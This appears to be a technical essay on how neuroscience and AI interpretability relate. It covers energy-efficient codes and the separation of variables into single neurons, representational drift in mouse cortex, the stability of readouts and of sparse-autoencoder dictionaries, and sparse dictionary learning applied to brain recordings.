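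Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, which adds noise to activity rather than penalizing it. If it removes each neuron half the time, a signal in one neuron disappears on half the steps, while a signal copied into four neurons disappears completely on only one in sixteen. Dropout therefore encourages redundancy for much the same reason that unreliable synapses do. Designers switch it off after training, and they train many large language models without it.

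An activation penalty is the closest counterpart to the energy used by a spike, but Whittington and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers penalise activations less often than weights. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* points out that a penalty on total activity is appropriate if energy use depends only on the number of spikes, and that this penalty allows many neurons to fire at low rates. A penalty on the number of active neurons instead favours a few that fire at high rates. Neither penalty accounts for the finding that a spike uses more energy when it reaches more synapses.

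### How an energy cost can separate variables

A squared activation penalty alone doesn't favor aligning features with neurons, since rotating an activation vector doesn't change its length. Whittington and colleagues show that the penalty can favor this alignment when activity cannot be negative.

Let e₁ and e₂ be independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. To encode them without negative activity, neurons need a baseline. A code with one variable per neuron can use

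e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1

and a code rotated by 45 degrees can use

(e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2

The mixed neurons need the higher baseline because both variables can push a neuron down at once. Each variable has a variance of 1/3, so each separate neuron has an average squared activity of 1/3 + 1² = 1.33, for a total of 2.67 across the two neurons. Each mixed neuron has the same variance but a squared baseline of 2, so its average is 2.33, for a total of 4.67. The mixed code therefore uses 75 percent more energy, even though the distances between responses are identical in the two codes.

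Their first theorem generalises this calculation. If the variables are independent and have the same symmetric range, then in the non-negative linear codes that use the least energy for a fixed total variance, each neuron represents at most one variable. In simulations with six independent variables, shallow networks separated the variables only when they had non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights. A sparsity penalty did not separate them. Deep networks trained on nonlinear data kept mixed neurons in their early layers and separated the variables in later ones.

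A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the variables and must predict those mixtures. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof, and the corrected paper restricts the theorem to codes that are linear in the variables. It also includes a counterexample to the original, more general version, using four ReLU neurons. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One neuron carries u when u is positive, another carries −u when u is negative, and two more do the same for v. Every neuron mixes both variables, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear code with equally large readout weights. It uses less because splitting a signal by its sign removes the need for a baseline.

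The correction matters for artificial networks because ReLUs make such codes easy to build. Four neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂ separately would use the same energy as the mixed four, 2/3, so penalizing squared activity doesn't favor separate variables in this example. If energy use grew with activity itself instead of its square, the mixed code would use slightly less, 0.94 against 1.00. That comparison reverses for sparse variables. When only e₁ is present, with value 1, the mixed neurons have a total activity of 1.41 and the separate ones a total of 1. The claim that saving energy produces single-variable neurons is therefore too strong, because the outcome depends on how energy use grows with activity and on the statistics of the variables.

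### When mixing is cheaper

Even among linear codes, mixing can save energy if the variables are not independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when this happens. It depends mostly on whether the variables reach their extremes together, because the extremes determine the baseline.

Suppose e₁ and e₂ take only the pairs of values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally often. Separate neurons still need a baseline of 1, and their total average squared activity is 3. But e₁ + e₂ now never falls below −1, so the mixed neurons need a baseline of only 1/√2, and their total is 2. Although e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated, the mixed code uses a third less energy because the corners of the square, where both variables are extreme, never occur.

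The full condition also involves the correlations between the variables, and a single data point can determine whether it is met. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset for which the best code had one variable per neuron. When they removed one point near a corner, the best code became mixed. A standard measure of statistical dependence did not predict which datasets would produce mixing.

They then trained nonlinear ReLU networks to report the location of a single bright pixel in an image as a region ("where") and a position within that region ("what"), each with nine values. With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden neurons separated the two variables when all combinations occurred. The neurons increasingly mixed the variables as combinations were removed from the corners of the nine-by-nine grid. Removing the diagonal did not have this effect, and correlations that left all the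 corners in place had a weaker effect than removing corners. Without the biological constraints, the neurons did not separate the variables even when these were independent.

Similar reasoning may explain a puzzle about grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In one experiment from 2019 their firing fields shifted towards rewards, and in another they did not. Whittington and colleagues note that the animals in the first experiment ran stereotyped routes between rewards, so location and behaviour did not vary independently. Their simulated cells similarly kept space and objects separate when objects moved between tasks, but warped their fields when objects stayed put. This explanation is plausible, though the two experiments presumably differed in other ways.

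Dorrell and colleagues compare non-negative firing to a ReLU and the penalty on weights to weight decay, both common in machine learning. But in their theory, only the penalty on activity favors separating variables, and ordinary training usually lacks one. The theory also assumes more neurons than variables. It explains when a network with spare neurons will mix variables, but it does not cover networks with too few neurons, where a theory is most needed for artificial networks. Zhou and Klindt's proof does not cover that case either. The supporting experiments also used small networks with known variables, so they don't show how much an activity penalty would reduce polysemanticity in a language model.

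### A known loss and an unknown one

Researchers who study a trained network know what its training minimised. For a language model, this is typically the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct next token, often with weight decay. Nobody has such a formula for a brain area, so neuroscientists propose an objective, work out the best code for it and compare that code with neural recordings.

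In *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina*, Balasubramanian and Berry tested whether the retina transmits information using as little energy as possible. They treated bursts of spikes from the retina's output cells as symbols, measured how noisy each kind of burst was and estimated the energy it used with a model of the cell. If the retina is efficient in this way, it should use noisy or energy-intensive bursts less often, and they report good agreement with this prediction. Estimating energy use independently makes this a stronger test than observing that activity is sparse, which many objectives would predict.

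Agreement still doesn't identify a single objective. A cell with mixed selectivity might help later neurons separate many combinations of conditions, as Rigotti and colleagues proposed. Mixed selectivity might also be the way to encode variables that never reach their extremes together using the least energy, as Dorrell and colleagues suggest. Training an animal on the missing combinations could distinguish these accounts. If the energy account is right, different cells should then tend to encode the different variables, whereas a need for flexible readout gives no reason to expect this change.

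Knowing a network's loss removes this uncertainty about the objective, but it does not determine the code. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its squared activity a hundred times higher without changing the network's function or its prediction loss. Weight decay would favour one scale over the other, but it leaves other choices open, such as which features share a neuron after a random start. The four-neuron codes for e₁ and e₂ make the same predictions with the same energy and the same total squared readout weights, but each neuron in one code follows a single variable, while every neuron in the other mixes two.

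## Representational drift and the stability of what a neuron means

A system that keeps learning can move between codes that serve its objective equally well without changing its performance. Something like this seems to happen in brains during representational drift, a gradual change over days or weeks in how individual neurons respond while the task and the animal's behaviour stay the same. Unlike a polysemantic neuron, which has several meanings at once, a drifting neuron may have a single meaning that changes from one month to the next.

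### Drift in mouse cortex

Laura Driscoll and colleagues published the best-known case of representational drift in 2017. For a month they imaged several hundred neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue. On any one day, different neurons fired at different places and together covered the whole maze. Rule, Loback and colleagues reanalysed these recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) and reported that 60 percent of the neurons with strong location tuning changed that tuning within two weeks, and 80 percent within 30 days. Some neurons came to prefer another place, and others lost or gained tuning. On each later day the researchers could still find a set of neurons that covered the maze, but it was a different set.

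In 2021, Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues found drift in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. They recorded from mice with implanted electrodes for 32 days. According to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, the recorded cells' activity together identified the odour throughout, but the cells that responded to each odour changed. A linear classifier trained on the first day's responses was close to chance by the end. The mouse olfactory bulb, which sends odour signals to the piriform cortex, seems much steadier. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses there over months, so the drift in the piriform cortex probably does not come from its input.

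Drift is slower in primary visual cortex, at least for simple stimuli. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) showed moving stripes to mice on 12 to 15 days over a month. The preferred orientation of a typical neuron drifted by about 0.3 degrees per day, or 6 degrees in 20 days.

*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports simultaneous recordings from four areas of mouse cortex. Six mice walked around a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic arm that carried a microscope, in 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days. The total of over 110,000 neurons pools all mice and sessions. A single session had between 763 and 8,300 neurons, and the researchers could match only about half of them between any two sessions. The correlation between activity patterns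 for the same place fell from 0.47 in neighbouring sessions to 0.12 in the most distant ones. The decline was roughly exponential, with a time constant of 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days.

The geometry of the code changed much less. For each session, Peters and colleagues measured how similar the population's activity was between every pair of 36 places in the maze. These similarities had an average correlation of 0.96 between sessions. Rotating one session's activity to fit another's, with reflections allowed, raised the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.98.

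This is good evidence that the relationships between places survived, but "rotation" suggests a more orderly process than the analysis can show. In a space with hundreds of axes, some rotation or reflection will map 36 points onto any other 36 points with the same geometry. The fit would be just as good if all the original neurons fell silent and new ones began firing at the same places in the maze. The comparison was also lenient, because scrambling the order of the places removed the similarity between neighbouring places that almost any population tuned to location would show.

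Peters and colleagues also found that when one of the four areas changed more or less than expected in a session, the others tended to do the same. The pattern remained after they accounted for the animals' movements and left out the early sessions. This could mean that something coordinates drift across the cortex. But one microscope recorded all four areas, so a poorly focused or misaligned session would affect them together. The reward also moved to the other side of the maze after the tenth session, so the task wasn't entirely constant.

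### Changes in behaviour that look like drift

Many neurons respond to an animal's own state as well as to the stimulus, so a change in that state can look like drift. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) analysed public recordings from mice that watched the same 30-second film in two blocks more than an hour apart. Activity in visual cortex was less similar between blocks than within them, as drift would cause. But the drop was largest in mice whose pupil size, a sign of arousal, changed most between blocks, and responses stayed fairly stable in mice whose state hardly changed.

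If arousal amplified each neuron's response to the film, the neurons that followed the film most reliably should also depend most on arousal. The recordings showed no such relationship. They better fit a model in which the film and the animal's state make separate contributions that add up, which makes these neurons linear mixed cells.

Suppose the film produces the activity pattern s across the population, and arousal adds a pattern b of the same length at right angles to s. The activity is s in a calm mouse and s + b in an aroused one. The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.71, although the response to the film is identical. An experimenter who ignored arousal would report drift, even though a readout along s would give the same value in both states.

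These data span hours, so they can't show what happens over weeks. Longer studies have partly addressed whether the animal's behavior or state explains drift. Bauer and colleagues found that running changed a neuron's preferred orientation too little to explain the drift, and that excluding the half of the changes most affected by the animal's state made little difference. When Peters and colleagues removed the part of the change that position, speed, acceleration and force could explain, the time constant rose only from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions.

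None of those four measurements shows where an animal is looking. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, preprint, July 2026) tested whether gaze changes over weeks. Fourteen people looked freely at photographs in six sessions over an average of three weeks, and some photographs appeared in every session. The further apart two sessions were, the more the participants' patterns of gaze differed. With repeated viewing, people also concentrated on smaller parts of each picture.

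The researchers dimmed the parts of each photograph that a participant had looked at the least, then passed the result through CORnet-S, an image-recognition network whose layers roughly correspond to areas of the visual system. They did not record any neurons. The network's weights stayed fixed, but in all four layers they examined, its activations for the same photograph differed more the further apart the sessions were.

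Changes in gaze can therefore produce what looks like drift in a system that is not changing. It is unknown how much of the drift in animals they explain. Dimming part of a picture is a crude substitute for moving the eyes, which shifts the whole image across the retina. Mice also lack the fovea that makes the direction of human gaze so important. Changes in gaze seem unlikely to explain drift in the piriform cortex, although a change in how an animal sniffs might have a similar effect.

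### Cells that keep their tuning

Some neurons hardly drift. The Transmitter cites a 2014 study in which face-selective neurons in monkeys kept the same responses for up to a year, and 2022 findings of long-term stability in rat motor cortex. Small changes in the rats' movements could explain the little drift that remained.

Head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way, are another stable case. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* describes a 2026 study in which these cells kept their preferred directions while mice explored a circular enclosure five days a week for four weeks. When mice visited each of four environments once a week, the preferred directions drifted more, but pairs of cells kept the same relationship. If every cell's preferred direction turns by the same angle, each cell's label changes without altering the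 geometry of the population.

Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, cautions in the same article that the study left out cells that lost their response from one day to the next. In an experiment that tracked 835 neurons, Bauer and colleagues similarly excluded 252 that gained orientation tuning and 171 that lost it, because they wanted to measure changes in preference. A study that counts such cells will find more drift than one that excludes them, so drift rates from different brain areas are hard to compare.

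The amount of drift also depends on how researchers summarise the spikes. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal coding carries more stable cortical visual representations than firing rate*, tracked neurons in mouse visual cortex for 15 consecutive days. Tuning was steadier from day to day when they described responses by the pattern of spikes over tens of milliseconds instead of by firing rate, especially for less reliable neurons. Some of the drift in firing rates may therefore matter little to a brain area that responds to spike timing. This possibility doesn't arise for an ordinary artificial neuron, which produces one number for each input and has no spike timing.

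Researchers now broadly accept that some representations drift, but they disagree about how much and about what to call drift. The Transmitter reports that at a meeting of roughly 100 neuroscientists at the Janelia Research Campus, five voted at the start that drift was largely a measurement artefact or the result of weak statistics, and nobody held that view by the end. People who attend a meeting about drift are not a neutral sample, though. One participant, David Leopold, objected to using "drift" for every departure from perfectly constant responses. The evidence for some real drift is strongest in parietal and piriform cortex. In visual cortex, drift is strongest for films and natural images, and I would want gaze measured before accepting an estimate of its size.

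### How a readout survives a rotating code

Drift is a problem for any later neuron whose connections were set for the old code. Let colour c and shape s each be 1 or −1, and let one neuron follow each variable, with activity measured relative to baseline. A later neuron reads colour with the weights (1, 0). If the code then rotates by 60 degrees, the two activities become

(0.5c − 0.87s, 0.87c + 0.5s)

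| Colour | Shape | Activity before | Activity after | Old colour readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.37, 1.37) | −0.37 |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (1.37, 0.37) | 1.37 |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1.37, −0.37) | −1.37 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0.37, −1.37) | 0.37 |

The distances between the four conditions are the same as before, but the colour cell and the shape cell have both become mixed cells. The old readout keeps half its colour signal, because cos 60° is 0.5, but it now also picks up 0.87 of the shape signal. It gets the colour wrong in two of the four conditions, which is no better than guessing.

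If only colour varied, the old readout would still give the right sign, at 0.5 or −0.5, but noise would flip that sign more often. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the error rate would rise from 2.3 to 16 percent. How much drift a fixed readout tolerates therefore depends on what else the same neurons represent.

No information has been lost, since the weights (0.5, 0.87) recover colour exactly. If the code rotates by 5 degrees per session, a readout that adjusts after every session only has to change its weight vector by about 9 percent of its length each time. If a third neuron has a weight of zero in the readout, its activity can drift in any way without requiring an adjustment.

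Rule and colleagues tested how well each of these solutions could work with real drift. They used linear decoders to estimate a mouse's position, speed and heading from roughly 100 to 150 parietal neurons tracked across 7 to 10 sessions. A decoder fitted to one day was less accurate on other days, and its error grew with the time between them. A single decoder fitted to all the days did better than it would have under random drift, but significantly worse than a separate decoder for each day.

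Part of the drift was therefore harmless to a well-chosen fixed readout. The drift lined up more closely with directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial than with directions that encoded location, though it was far from perfectly aligned with either. Its overlap with the location directions still exceeded chance, so Rule and colleagues expect any fixed readout to fail eventually. Relying on a stable minority of cells wouldn't help much, because at most 1 percent of cells were among the most informative tenth every day.

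The researchers then let a decoder keep learning with a simple rule that adjusts each weight according to its input and the latest error. Weight changes of about 10 percent per day were enough to match the decoder fitted to all days. For simulated random drift, the same rule needed changes of 93 percent per day. When they pooled 1,238 cells from different mice, the required change fell below 4 percent per day, which suggests that a real neuron with thousands of inputs would need only small adjustments.

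This makes a slowly adapting readout plausible, but the decoder could calculate its error because it constantly received the mouse's true position. A brain area would need an error signal from somewhere else. Rule and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that this signal could come from mismatches with the outside world or with other brain areas.

### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

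A deployed network with frozen weights does not drift, but the mix of inputs can change, as in the experiment with CORnet-S. For example, a neuron might respond to both Korean text and academic citations. If someone labels it each month based on the texts that users submit, the label can change when the users change, even though the neuron is the same.

What a neuron in an artificial network represents really changes only when the weights change, so the closest counterpart to drift is continued training. The neurons keep their identities, so researchers can compare neuron 212 before and after without the matching errors that affect brain imaging. Fine-tuning is less similar to drift because it usually trains the network on new data for a new purpose, which neuroscientists would call learning. Retraining from a different random seed is even less similar because it produces a separate network,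 so the comparison is like one between two mice rather than one mouse at two times.

To see how continued training can cause drift, take a network with two hidden neurons and no ReLU, which computes

y = vᵀWx

where W holds the incoming weights and v the outgoing ones. Rotating both W and v by the same angle leaves the output unchanged, and also leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. Neither the loss nor weight decay resists such a rotation, so random variation in the training examples can push the network around a circle of equally good solutions. If each push turns the code by 5 degrees in a random direction, it takes about 144 pushes to turn it by a typical 60 degrees. A ReLU removes most of this freedom, for the same reason that it can make neuron axes privileged. Networks with ReLUs can still drift in other ways, for example when one redundant neuron takes over from another.

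Several models of the brain work on this principle. The Simons Foundation (2023) describes one from the Flatiron Institute and Harvard, in which noisy changes to synapses move a network among equally good codes. In 2025, Farhad Pashakhanloo showed that the noise can come from stimuli the network has learned to ignore. In his simulations, these stimuli kept disturbing the weights, which caused drift in how the network represented the relevant stimuli. Drift was faster when the irrelevant stimuli varied more or had more dimensions. It appeared under both biologically inspired learning rules and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks.

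Bauer and colleagues combined noise with learning from experience in a model of visual cortex. Each synaptic weight changes by

Δw = ρ(w)(kH + ξ)

where H is Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, k sets its strength, ξ is random change, and ρ(w) makes large synapses change more than small ones. With normal visual input, the Hebbian term counteracts the noise and keeps each neuron near its preferred orientation.

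The model is based on an experiment in which mice spent four weeks wearing goggles that let them see only one orientation. The neurons' preferences drifted towards that orientation, but the total amount of drift was about the same as in normal conditions. Most of the shift reversed after the goggles came off. Fine-tuning a network on narrow data resembles this experiment more than it resembles drift under constant conditions.

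These models show that a network's representations can drift while its performance stays constant, as long as it keeps learning. They have little relevance to large language models, whose training usually ends with very small weight updates and then stops. They also do not explain polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can respond to both cats and cars in a network whose weights are fixed.

Drift in a network would affect the people studying it more than the network itself. Continued training adjusts each layer together with the layers that read from it, so the network's own readouts can adapt to the drift. A linear probe trained on an earlier version is a fixed readout, so it can fail even while the network works as well as before.

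### A changing network or a changing dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) introduce another source of apparent change, because they can produce different latents even when the network's weights are identical. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, only around 30 percent were shared between seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activity were more consistent across seeds than a popular type that fixes the number of active latents.

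Two equally good dictionaries can disagree. Suppose a network represents an angle as a point on a ring, and an SAE has four latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If all angles are equally common, latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees reconstruct the ring exactly as well as latents at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Yet each latent in one dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its closest match in the other. Someone who trained the two dictionaries months apart might wrongly conclude that every feature had shifted by 45 degrees.

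Results from different seeds still partly agree. Bricken and colleagues' DNA latent had a close match in a separately trained transformer, and the latents that Bhalla and colleagues compared matched in their activity along a curve even though their directions differed. Some of the 70 percent of latents without a match may likewise divide the same underlying structure in different ways.

Researchers can detect change in the network by applying the same SAE dictionary to two versions of it. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base language models to the chat models fine-tuned from them. The SAEs also reconstructed the chat models' activations well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much. Good reconstruction suggests that fine-tuning left most of the directions in place. However, reconstruction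 could still be good if the dictionary missed a new feature that is rarely active, because such a feature contributes little to the average error.

If researchers instead train a new dictionary for each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), they need to know how much two dictionaries for the same checkpoint differ. If two dictionaries trained on identical weights with different random seeds share 30 percent of their latents, then 30 percent agreement between checkpoints is no evidence that the network has changed. Brain recordings need the same kind of baseline, because an electrode that slips or a program that matches the wrong cells can make stable neurons appear to drift. Comparing two halves of a single session reveals only the errors that arise within a day.

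## Sparse dictionary learning applied to brain recordings

Interpretability researchers took sparse dictionaries partly from neuroscience, and neuroscientists are now applying the newer versions to the brain. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain the receptive fields of simple cells in visual cortex (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They fitted their dictionary to images, and each entry stood for a neuron. Neuroscientists who fit an SAE to recordings instead start with the neurons and look for the features combined in their activity.

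Researchers apply sparse dictionary learning to brain recordings in three ways. Some fit a dictionary directly to the recorded activity. Some train a model on the recordings and fit a dictionary to the model's activations. Others fit a dictionary to a language or vision model and use the dictionary's latents to predict brain responses. All three methods produce latents with readable labels, but they provide very different evidence about neurons.

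### Dictionaries fitted to recorded activity

The simplest approach replaces a network's activation vector with spike counts, one for each recorded neuron in a short time window. NLDisco, a software package from 2025, works much like this. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* explains that the package's developers borrowed the idea from AI interpretability. They train sparse encoder-decoder models on recordings and, in the *NLDisco* tutorial, then look for latents that correspond to behavioural or environmental variables. In validation on synthetic data, the package recovered the features the developers had built into the data. This check is necessary, but it can't show whether real recordings have the structure that the software assumes.

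Sparse Component Analysis (SCA) looks for a few factors instead of a large dictionary. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, designed it for areas where most neurons take part in several computations. Let X hold the activity of every neuron at every time point. SCA computes factors Z = XU, rebuilds the activity as ZV, and minimises

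‖A(X − ZV)‖² + λ₁ Σ|Z| + λ₂ ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

leaving out some constant offsets. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and A weights the time points so that busy periods don't dominate quiet ones. The second term favours factors that are inactive much of the time. The third pushes the factors' directions towards right angles.

Sparsity can help separate processes that are active at different times. Suppose there are two such processes, and the true factors are (1, 0) during the first and (0, 1) during the second. The absolute values of the factors add up to 1 in both cases. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees fits the neural activity equally well, but the sum rises to 1.41 because both factors are now active during both processes. SCA penalizes this sum, so the true factors give a better solution than the rotated ones, whereas PCA often mixes them.

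SCA stops recovering the true factors when the processes overlap too much. Suppose two processes each have an activity of 1 for 100 ms and overlap for t ms. The true factors have a total activity of 200. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one factor that tracks the sum of the processes and another that tracks their difference, with a total activity of 1.41 × (200 − t). This total falls below 200 when t exceeds about 58 ms, so SCA returns the rotated factors instead.

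In motor cortex recordings from reaching monkeys, SCA separated factors for preparing a reach, carrying it out and holding a posture. Earlier researchers had found preparation and execution factors by specifying when each process was likely to occur. SCA found them without this timing information, so the result is a better check than a synthetic dataset. When monkeys pedalled with their hands, SCA also found factors related to stopping, and factors specific to each arm that combined when both arms moved.

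Most motor cortex neurons are active during both preparation and execution, but the two processes use directions at right angles. This is a fairly clear biological example of rotation without superposition. However, SCA penalises overlapping directions, so it could not easily have found superposition here, although researchers can weaken that penalty.

### Overlapping responses in a single neuron

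DUNL (Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning) separates responses that overlap in time, and it can do so within one neuron. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes it as a convolutional sparse autoencoder. His group published the method in *Neuron* in March 2025, but he says the work preceded the popularity of SAEs for language models. Leaving aside the adjustments for spike counts, the model of a neuron's average activity is

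r(t) = b + Σⱼ Σₛ gⱼ(s) xⱼ(t − s)

where b is the baseline. The kernel gⱼ is the time course of the response to one kind of event, and xⱼ lists when those events occurred and how strongly. Most entries of xⱼ are zero. The encoder estimates the xⱼ, the decoder adds up the corresponding kernels, and training adjusts the kernels to fit the recording.

One application was to dopamine neurons, which respond both to an event's salience (how much it stands out) and to its value (how good it is). Suppose salience adds 4, 2 and 0 spikes in three successive time bins, while value adds 0, 3 and 3. These invented kernels give:

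| Event | Salience | Value | Spikes above baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward | 1 | 1 | 4, 5, 3 | 12 |
| Large reward | 1 | 2 | 4, 8, 6 | 18 |
| Loud tone without reward | 2 | 0 | 8, 4, 0 | 12 |

Researchers can distinguish the small reward from the tone by the time course of the response, but not by its total. DUNL works with single trials, so it can estimate both amplitudes for each event without averaging across events.

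In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) applied DUNL to recordings from a mouse freely exploring objects in a box. They measured light from dopamine axons through optical fibres in the striatum. They expected axons in the ventral striatum to carry only value, and axons in the dorsal striatum to combine value with signals such as movement or threat. The most stable model had one kernel for the ventral striatum and two for the dorsal striatum, as this hypothesis predicts. But an optical fibre collects light from many axons, so the two dorsal kernels could come from different axons that each carry one signal. The single ventral kernel also doesn't show that the ventral signal is value.

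Ba writes that biological neurons "typically encode multiple human-understandable concepts in superposition". This is reasonable if "superposition" means that the responses add up, as waves do, but it does not imply that the brain stores more features than it has neurons. A large population of dopamine neurons encodes two variables, salience and value, which looks more like redundancy than compression. Ba also calls these neurons' responses mixed selectivity, and that term fits the evidence better.

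DUNL has more unknowns than measurements because each of several kinds of event could start in any time bin. With two kinds of event and a recording of 1,000 bins, there are about 2,000 possible events to explain 1,000 measurements. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, as it does when features outnumber neurons. But the responses in DUNL overlap because they last longer than the gap between events, which would happen however many neurons the brain had.

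Ba asks whether the components from DUNL and SAEs are the true ones, since a person usually has to label them. He proposes studying puzzles, games and play, whose rules limit the algorithms an animal or network could be using.

### A dictionary inside a model of mouse visual cortex

Recordings from different mice contain different neurons, so researchers can't simply combine them into one table of spike counts. POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging from 256 mice, avoids this problem by converting every recording into a common set of activations, which it uses to predict what the animal saw and did. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on 64 of POYO+'s activations, just before its final linear layer. The SAE had 192 latents and kept only the most active ones for each input. It reconstructed the activations best when it kept 20.

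Adding the SAE reduced POYO+'s accuracy only slightly. The original model identified the direction of moving stripes about 45 percent of the time, and their flicker rate about as often. With the SAE, accuracy stayed above 40 percent on both tasks, compared with chance levels of 12.5 percent for direction and 20 percent for flicker rate. The latents were clearly more selective than the original activations, though still broadly tuned. The stripes came in 40 combinations of direction and flicker rate, and a typical latent responded to 40 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for a typical original activation.

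Freeman and colleagues then tested whether they could remove one kind of information. In some mice, only one type of inhibitory neuron glowed, either SST or VIP cells. POYO+ had not been trained to report the cell type, but a classifier could read it from the activations. When they set the latents associated with SST cells to zero, accuracy for SST recordings fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while accuracy for VIP recordings did not change significantly.

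Some of this drop is unsurprising because the researchers chose those latents for their ability to predict SST cells. The lack of damage to VIP decoding is more informative because it suggests the SAE partly separated the two cell types. Freeman and colleagues think SST decoding survived in part because some latents carried information about both types.

They compare the ablation to a lesion experiment, but the ablation alters POYO+ and leaves SST activity in the mice unchanged. The result would be the same even if the mouse's cortex made no use of the difference between the two cell types. The latents describe how POYO+ organises what it extracted from the recordings. They can suggest hypotheses about cortex, which need testing in the recordings or in another experiment.

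*BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations* describes a similar dictionary, with 4,096 latents, for BrainLM, a model trained on functional MRI scans of people at rest. The paper uses the dictionary to break down the model's prediction of a person's fluid intelligence, so the result is again directly about the model and only indirectly about the brain.

### Language-model features as predictors of brain responses

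The third use applies the dictionary to a language model's activations instead of brain recordings. Researchers play sentences or stories to people in a scanner, run the same text through the model, and convert its activations into SAE latents. They then fit a regression that predicts each voxel's response from the latents. They use latents because raw activations often predict brain responses well, but that fit explains little when neither the model nor the brain is well understood.

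Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used recordings from eight people who listened to 200 sentences three times each in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. Their predictors were latents from Gemma 2 2B and surprisal, which measures how improbable the words are according to the model. For each voxel, one regression selected a small set of latents, and a second fitted weights for those latents and surprisal together.

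The better of the researchers' two dictionaries had 32,000 latents. An average of 18 latents per voxel predicted responses about as well as the model's 2,304 raw activations. Predicting the voxels that responded most to difficult sentences required only surprisal. Predicting those that responded to abstract or concrete sentences also required the latents, and a latent for scenery was selected for 156 of 160 such voxels. In another group of voxels, which earlier analyses had not explained, the researchers found a subset tuned to people and relationships.

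One of the most frequently selected latents was active on the first token of every sentence, so its average over a sentence depended on the number of Gemma tokens. The brain presumably doesn't track that number. But the sentences all had the same number of words, and rare words split into more tokens, so the latent probably predicted brain responses because its average tracked rare words.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used longer recordings, with about six hours of stories for each of eight people. They had GPT-4 sort the latents of two language models into types and checked a sample by hand. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, predictions from all latents correlated with voxel responses at 0.304 on average. Latents labelled as semantic reached 0.285 alone. Random sets of latents reached 0.198 when matched for number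 and 0.213 when matched for variance, so the semantic latents' advantage wasn't just due to their number.

Guo and colleagues also used earlier neuroscience to predict which of five brain regions should respond to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or place. Seven of the 25 pairings were significant, and six of those were among the ten they had predicted. This supports the idea that the latents capture distinctions that matter to the brain. Removing semantic latents made predictions of brain activity worse, but this intervention changed only the predictors, not the brain.

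*Back to the Feature* predicts recordings from electrodes on the human cortex, and finds that different regions depend on different SAE features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched each voxel in visual cortex to the most similar latent from several vision models. The closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average was 0.24. The best of 150,000 unrelated latents would reach about 0.05 by chance over 9,000 images, so the matches are real but mostly weak.

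In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant use "superposition" to describe word embeddings that represent more semantic features than they have dimensions. This makes regression weights ambiguous, because different combinations of features can give the same prediction. They replace the embeddings with sparse ones, which according to the Gallant Lab predict brain responses equally well and are easier to interpret. The superposition they remove is in the embeddings, so their result is not evidence of superposition in the brain.

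### What each use can show about neurons

| Use | Dictionary fitted to | Main checks | Bearing on how neurons code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recorded activity | Synthetic data, known factors | Direct, if the recording separates single neurons |
| Inside a model of recordings | The model's activations | Decoding accuracy, ablation in the model | Indirect, through hypotheses to test in the recordings |
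| Predicting the brain | A language or vision model's activations | Prediction of unseen responses | Shows what information a region responds to, but not how neurons divide it |

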